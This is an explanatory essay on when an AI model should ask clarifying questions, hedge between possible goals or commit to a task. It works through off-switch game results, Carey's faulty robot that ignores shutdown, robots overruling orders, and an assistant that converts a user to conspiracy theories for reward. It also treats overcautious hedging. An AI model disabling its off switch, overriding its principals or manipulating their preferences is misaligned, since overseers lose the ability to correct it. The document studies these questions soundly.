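How strongly a model should be encouraged to ask questions depends on how many requests are complete. Moderate encouragement made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask 24 more unneeded questions per 100 complete requests and miss 72 fewer needed ones per 100 incomplete requests. If half of all requests are complete, this is an improvement as long as a missed question does more than a third as much harm as an unneeded one. If 95% are complete, a missed question has to do more than six times as much harm. In either case, the encouragement would look better on a benchmark in which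 every task is incomplete.

None of these experiments measured how much an unneeded question burdens a real person. The simulated users reply whenever the agent asks, and they have no other work to return to. Dong and colleagues penalize every question equally, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize messages over a certain length, but both penalties are assumptions about the user's effort.

*CollabLLM* (2025) comes closer, because it had people rate an AI writing assistant during a conversation. Its rating scale lists needing repeated clarifications as a sign of a poor assistant and asking follow-up questions that move the document forward as a sign of a good one. But these ratings cover the whole exchange, so they can't measure the burden of a single question.

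### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI says the assistant should avoid such mistakes by considering which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking clarifying questions "as appropriate".

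This is close to the theory of information value, because the user's answer would change what the assistant does with the files. If the same action is right under every plausible reading, the assistant has no reason under the rule to ask and should proceed. But "as appropriate" doesn't specify how much doubt justifies an interruption, which depends on how valuable the user's attention is.

Instead of asking, an assistant can sometimes state its assumption and start work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the spec included the guideline "state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". For example, an assistant could say it will sort the files into folders by date, and then start. This takes a moment of the user's attention and loses no time if the assumption is right. If it is wrong, the user can stop the assistant early. Before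 a step the user can't reverse, such as deleting the files, the assistant has to ask and wait for a reply.

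## Whether remaining doubt and changing preferences justify continued hedging

An instruction like "just make the parfait" removes most of an assistant's doubt but never all of it, because the person may have misspoken. An assistant that inferred the goal from someone's movements may have misread them. If its list of possible goals omits the true one, it can become very sure of a wrong one, like the helper that was 94% sure of a meal when the person wanted soup. People also give orders they later regret and change their minds halfway through a task. An assistant that hedges can still commit later, whereas committing can involve a step it can't undo, such as pouring the milk. It might therefore seem right to keep hedging while any doubt remains, but since some doubt always remains, the assistant would never stop hedging.

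But if this argument justifies waiting now, it will justify waiting in every later round too, and the person will never get breakfast. The argument needs a rule for how much delay a given amount of doubt justifies.

### What a 5% doubt is worth

Suppose the assistant's belief in the leading goal is $p$, and waiting one round would reveal the goal for certain. By the threshold rule, waiting pays only if

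$$(1-p) \times \text{loss from a wrong commitment} > \text{delay cost}.$$

At 95% confidence, a wrong commitment must therefore lose the person more than 20 times as much as a round of delay.

| Belief in the leading goal | Waiting pays if a wrong start loses more than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5 rounds of delay |
| 90% | 10 rounds |
| 95% | 20 rounds |
| 99% | 100 rounds |
| 99.9% | 1,000 rounds |

The small doubt that always remains is a good reason to confirm grave and irreversible acts, but a poor reason to delay when a mistake would do little harm. In the two-meal example, a wrong start loses only eight times as much as a round of delay, so a helper that is 95% sure should start cooking. But if an assistant is about to delete a folder and the user can confirm in ten seconds, an assistant that is 99.99% sure should still ask whenever a wrong deletion would lose more than about 28 hours of work.

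The same calculation limits the total wait. Even a complete answer is worth at most the remaining doubt, $1-p$, times the loss from a mistake. If a mistake is as bad as 100 rounds of delay, a 5% doubt can justify at most five rounds of waiting, however the assistant uses them.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if it brings information that could change the decision. A single signal that is right 80% of the time can't change the decision of an assistant that is already 95% sure. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a round of delay and the assistant must act after one signal, that signal has to be right more than 96% of the time to justify waiting. A direct question may be that reliable, unlike a glance at a shelf.

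If no more information is coming, waiting is pointless, however bad a mistake would be. The assistant may still have good reason not to act. Suppose a correct deletion saves the user a minute and a wrong one loses them a week. An assistant that is 95% sure and can't ask should leave the files alone, but it can decide that immediately.

All of this assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate. If it is right only 80% of the time when it is 95% confident, it should wait whenever a mistake loses more than five rounds, as in the two-meal example. It can correct for this by checking its past guesses against what people turned out to want and lowering its confidence accordingly, which makes it hedge for longer but still lets it stop.

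An incomplete list of goals is harder to correct for, because waiting doesn't add soup to the list. The robot in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* estimates how much its list is missing. It has a language model propose goals many times over and groups the proposals that mean the same thing. If $n$ is the number of proposals and $f_1$ the number of goals proposed exactly once, the estimated probability that the next proposal would already be on the list is

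$$1 - \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The robot stops collecting proposals when this estimate reaches 0.95, for example when 40 proposals include 2 goals that came up only once. It then drops those two goals. The estimate measures what the language model is likely to suggest, so a person with an unusual goal may want one that the robot has dropped. If the person's steering fits none of the robot's goals, the robot hands back control and uses the mismatch to propose new ones. This gives the person a way to reach the missing goal, which hedging among the listed goals would not do.

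### The off-switch game

Doubt about what a person wants can also give a robot a reason to let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The robot doesn't know $U$, which may be negative. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

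Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

If the person always makes the right choice, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

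Suppose a robot is about to clear out a fridge. Clearing it is worth 10 if the owner wants it done and −40 if the owner was saving the food for a party. The table shows the expected result for different levels of confidence that the owner wants the fridge cleared.

| Robot's confidence | Acts without waiting | Waits for an owner who is always right | Waits for an owner who is right 90% of the time |
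|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8.35 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 8.87 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.0 |

As the robot becomes more confident, it gains less by waiting. The gain falls to zero when the robot is certain if its owner is always right, but if the owner makes mistakes, the gain becomes negative once the robot is more than about 97% confident. By its own estimate, the robot would then do better to disable its off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

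Sometimes a robot is right to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly confident would also stop a sensible adult from switching it off.

A designer could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, the added uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

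The game also leaves out the loss from delay. If waiting for the owner's reply subtracts 1 in the fridge example, the robot should act without waiting once it is more than 97.5% confident, even if the owner never makes mistakes. The game gives the robot a reason to defer only while it is unsure, so it doesn't show that a robot should wait for approval forever.

### When the robot's model is wrong

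*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person values, then does what seems best by that estimate. If its model of the person is right, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

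The result is different when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. A robot might think a cook cares only about taste and speed, when the cook also hates washing up. An order to make everything in one pan then looks like a mistake, so the robot overrules it. In simulations, robots whose models were missing such features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models contained irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

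They also propose a way for the robot to check its model. At first, the robot obeys every order and calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. For a robot using their method, the answer should nearly always be to obey, because some set of values usually makes a single order sensible. If the robot often can't find such values, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, checking ten orders this way was enough to improve the results of robots whose models lacked features, without harming the others.

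Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot that guards against some errors in its model is still exposed to the others. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person values. One robot in ten has a sign error in its software that makes the −50 look like +54, so it takes the risky act whatever the person says.

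The disaster happens 5% of the time and subtracts 2.5 from the average result. The other cases can't make up for this, since they are worth at most 2 each. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty robot sees no reason to. If the programmers force the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe act and switch off any robot that ignores the order. The average result is then 0.9.

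Carey's faulty robot is unsure what the person values, which is supposed to make it cautious, but it judges the risky act best under both possibilities and expects to learn nothing useful by waiting. More hedging between the candidate goals would not have prevented the disaster. The possibility that an assistant's model is wrong is therefore a weak argument for hedging, since the assistant would use the same model to decide how to hedge.

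### Committing while staying interruptible

In Carey's example, the solution that works is a robot that acts but stops when someone tells it to. A robot can commit to a course of action and still accept correction. For example, it can start making oatmeal as soon as it is fairly sure the cook wants it, and still stop if the cook tells it to.

Starting at once while staying interruptible can also be better for the person than waiting. In the two-meal example, a helper that is 95% sure gets 9 by waiting a round for the answer and an average of 9.6 by starting at once. The average rises to 9.8 if the cook can stop a wrong start early enough to halve the loss.

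Carey argues that designers should make shutdown depend on as little as possible, such as one small module they have checked, instead of on everything the robot believes about people. This is hard because the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can and if it gains even slightly by doing so. Rewarding the robot for being off can also make it switch itself off when nobody asked. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate safety objectives that take priority over the task reward. It argues that no single reward function can satisfy a standard set of five conditions for accepting correction in every problem of the kind it studies, where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward.

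Certainty about the goal doesn't remove the need for an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know exactly what a person values and still lack a fact that the person has. If the cook has just noticed that the milk is sour, the cook must be able to stop the robot from pouring it, even though the robot is right that the cook is making a parfait.

An off switch doesn't help when the harm happens faster than a person can react. For example, nobody can stop an email after it has been sent. If a mistake would be serious, the assistant can draft the email without asking, then wait for confirmation before sending it.

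### People who change their minds

Even an assistant that is certain of a person's goal may have to allow for the goal changing, as with the mason who went indoors when it rained. Whether the assistant should wait depends on how the chance of a change develops over time.

Suppose a cook has a 2% chance of changing their mind in each round, however long they have already stuck with their choice, and the dish takes ten rounds to make. The chance of a change before it is ready is about 18%. If the helper first waits five rounds to see whether the cook still wants the dish, the wait doesn't lower the chance of a change during the ten rounds of cooking that follow.

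Now suppose the cook is still deciding. The chance of a change of mind is 20% in the first round and halves each round after that. The table compares the two cooks, assuming a change during cooking wastes 8, each round of waiting loses 1, and the helper notices any change while it waits.

| Rounds waited | Steady cook: chance of a change | Steady cook: expected loss | Settling cook: chance of a change | Settling cook: expected loss |
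|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1.46 | 35% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 18% | 2.46 | 19% | 2.50 |
| 2 | 18% | 3.46 | 10% | 2.77 |
| 3 | 18% | 4.46 | 5% | 3.39 |

The helper should start immediately for the steady cook and after one round for the settling cook. If a round of delay lost only 0.5, the helper should wait two rounds for the settling cook. Even for someone whose preferences are settling, waiting stops being worthwhile long before a change of mind becomes impossible. If people become more likely to change their minds as time passes, the helper should start sooner.

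For the steady cook, making changes less wasteful is more useful than waiting, which gains nothing. If the helper can reduce the waste from 8 to 2, for example by adding last the ingredients that suit only one dish, the expected loss falls from 1.46 to 0.37. That reduction would be worth a full round of extra work.

Waiting can also make the helper less sure of the goal. Suppose it is 95% confident that the cook wants a parfait rather than oatmeal, the only alternative, and the cook has a 2% chance in each round of switching between them without saying so. After ten rounds with no new evidence, the helper should be only 80% confident. If it then hesitates because it is less sure, it is reacting to doubt caused by its own delay.

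### Robots helping people who switch goals

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, tested a robot arm with people who switched goals during a task. Twelve participants steered the arm to pick up one of three items of stationery. In some trials they kept the same goal, in others they switched once, and in others they switched to a second item and then back to the first. A sound signalled each switch when the arm crossed an invisible line in the workspace.

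Participants used the arm without help, with ordinary assistance, and with a system that also let them feel what the robot had inferred. Ordinary assistance hedged by mixing the movements for all three items according to the robot's estimate of which one the person wanted. The third system added a force. When the estimate was uncertain, the force resisted movement, but less so in the direction the robot had inferred. When the estimate was more certain, the force pulled the arm in that direction.

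Ordinary assistance made people faster than no assistance, but it did not noticeably reduce disagreement, which Chen and colleagues measured by how much the directions of the person's and the robot's commands differed. When participants switched back and forth, disagreement was greater with ordinary assistance than with none. The third system reduced both disagreement and completion time, and ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

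Spreading help over several goals was therefore not enough for the robot to keep up with people who switched. Letting them feel its guess worked better, perhaps because they could tell when it hadn't detected the change. But the force they felt also pulled them in the robot's direction, which may explain some of the improvement by making their commands agree with it more. The participants also switched in response to a sound, so the study doesn't show how often people change their minds or whether their preferences settle.

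Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot responds to a change of goal after it happens. It tracks several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. When no subset fits any recipe, it infers that the person has changed their mind. It then looks for past actions that are still relevant, starting by discarding those that the fewest recipes use.

Ghose and colleagues tested this in simulation on all 870 ordered pairs of their 30 recipes. After a switch, the robot identified the new recipe sooner than one using an earlier method designed for changing goals, and the two partners needed fewer extra steps. In one demonstration with a real robot, a researcher began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The robot had already fetched yoghurt and a glass for the smoothie. When the researcher put the yoghurt in the glass instead of the blender, the robot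 recognised the switch and began helping with the parfait, which also used the yoghurt and glass.

This is a promising way to help people who change their minds, because the robot helps with the current goal and keeps what it can when that goal changes. But the simulated people changed goals at most once, the robot had a complete list of recipes, and neither partner could choose to wait. The results therefore don't show how the robot would compare with one that waited.

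### Preferences that the assistant influences

In the cases so far, people change their minds for their own reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers assistants that can cause the change. In one example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He objects to the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who enjoys such material, so every later exposure scores 100. A system that scores each exposure by Bob's reaction at the time and maximizes the total will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

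Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an assistant whose user can change in this way. The table shows four of them.

| How the objective judges the assistant's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| By what the person wants at each moment | The assistant gains by making the person easier to please |
| By what the person wants at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up satisfied |
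| By what the person wanted at the start | The assistant may hold the person to wishes they have given up |
| By whether every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

They find that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The last row can require the assistant to do nothing when the person's possible selves disagree, but this doesn't necessarily support endless hedging, because holding back can also influence the person. In a kitchen, for example, a robot that keeps offering alternatives may unsettle a cook who had already decided.

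In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. With encouragement from his AI assistant he could become one, but he would then dislike the life. The assistant already knows what Derek wants now and what he would want later, but not which of these should count. Waiting is useful for doubts that evidence can resolve, but this is a question of values, so watching him for longer won't answer it.

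An assistant should at least avoid treating a preference it influenced as proof that it chose correctly. Suppose a cook asks for oatmeal, the robot starts a parfait because parfaits are easier, and the cook says "fine, a parfait then". If the robot counts that as a success, it will learn to start whatever is easiest and let people adjust. It should record the request for oatmeal and judge its choice by that request, but still finish the parfait if the cook now wants one.

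### Who decides that a goal is settled

Engineers usually treat an explicit instruction as settling what the user wants. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), once a user's goal is known or explicitly specified, a robot can plan its help with standard methods that don't need to estimate the probability of each possible goal.

An instruction is strong evidence of what a person wants, but it is not always conclusive. Suppose people name the wrong dish 2% of the time. If the helper thought oatmeal and a parfait equally likely, a request for a parfait makes it 98% sure, and it should start making the parfait. If the person has had oatmeal on nine mornings out of ten, the same request makes the helper only 84% sure, which is below the threshold of 0.875 in the two-meal example. A quick "Parfait today?" is worth asking if it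 loses the person less than about 1.2. If the person says yes, and they are no more likely to slip than before, the helper becomes 99.6% sure, and asking again would be worth almost nothing.

When a person gives an instruction, they are also deciding to give up the other options, as if they had picked a menu with one item. A helper that keeps hedging afterwards overrules that decision. This is a reason to let the person decide at what point their goal is settled, even if the helper could predict their choice better than they can. Milli and colleagues' robot does better than an obedient one only if its model of the person is good enough, and the person can't easily check this.

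There are exceptions. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. Some orders also affect people who had no part in giving them. In such cases the assistant may have good reason to refuse an order or check with somebody else, and it should say so, because quietly continuing to hedge would leave the person waiting without knowing why.

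Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. Both instructions are explicit, and the first was about this very situation. Alice can't use the assistant to resist temptation if it always follows her latest instruction, but if it always follows the first, she can't change her mind, even for good reasons.

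Asking Alice which food she wants now would not help, because she has just said. The assistant should have asked her how she would cancel the first instruction when she gave it. She might have chosen a half-hour wait, for example, after which the assistant would do as she asked. The assistant would still be delaying her, but for a time she had set.
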